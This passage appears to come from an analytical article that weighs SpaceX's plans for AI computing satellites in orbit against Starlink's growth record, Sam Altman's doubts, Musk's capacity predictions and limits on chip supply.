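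The first AI1 launch is about a year away, so the record suggests a delay of months rather than years. But the target is the fourth quarter, so a delay of three months would push the launch into 2028. A demonstration by the end of 2027 seems roughly as likely as not.

Starlink is a better guide than Starship to the 1 GW rate, because it shows how quickly SpaceX can go from a first satellite to thousands. SpaceX launched two prototypes in February 2018 and a first batch of 60 satellites 15 months later, in May 2019. It launched about 830 in 2020 and roughly 2,000 in 2023, its fifth year of launching Starlink in bulk. A gigawatt a year would take about 6,700 AI1 satellites, more than three times the 2023 number, and each would be much heavier than a Starlink satellite.

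SpaceX should be able to move faster than it did with Starlink. It has far more money, years of experience with mass production, and a rocket with several times Falcon 9's capacity. If AI1 went from a first launch in late 2027 to 1 GW a year by the end of 2030, it would have grown much faster than Starlink did but reached that rate three years late.

### Altman's doubts

Griessel reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has challenged the idea that Starmind could provide a meaningful amount of AI computing. Altman is not neutral, since OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and relies on data centres on the ground.

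There are still good reasons to share his doubt. AI1 can't compete at today's launch costs, and cheaper launches wouldn't solve the problem of chips that fail in orbit.

One working AI1 satellite in 2027 wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Altman's objection is about scale. To settle it, SpaceX would have to launch thousands of satellites and show that customers will pay enough for their output to cover the cost of replacing them.

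At the other extreme, Musk predicted in February 2026 that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). But even if SpaceX met each of his June targets, from 1 GW a year at the end of 2027 to 100 GW a year two years later, and then held that pace, it would have only about 150 GW in orbit by February 2031.

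Those satellites would also need a large share of the world's chips. Musk said in June that the existing chip industry seemed likely to reach about 100 GW of AI computing a year. If SpaceX launched 100 GW a year, it would use all of that output, leaving none for data centres on the ground, including its own. Musk's proposed solution is Terafab, a giant chip factory that SpaceX plans to build with Tesla. Tom's Hardware points out that neither company has ever manufactured a chip.
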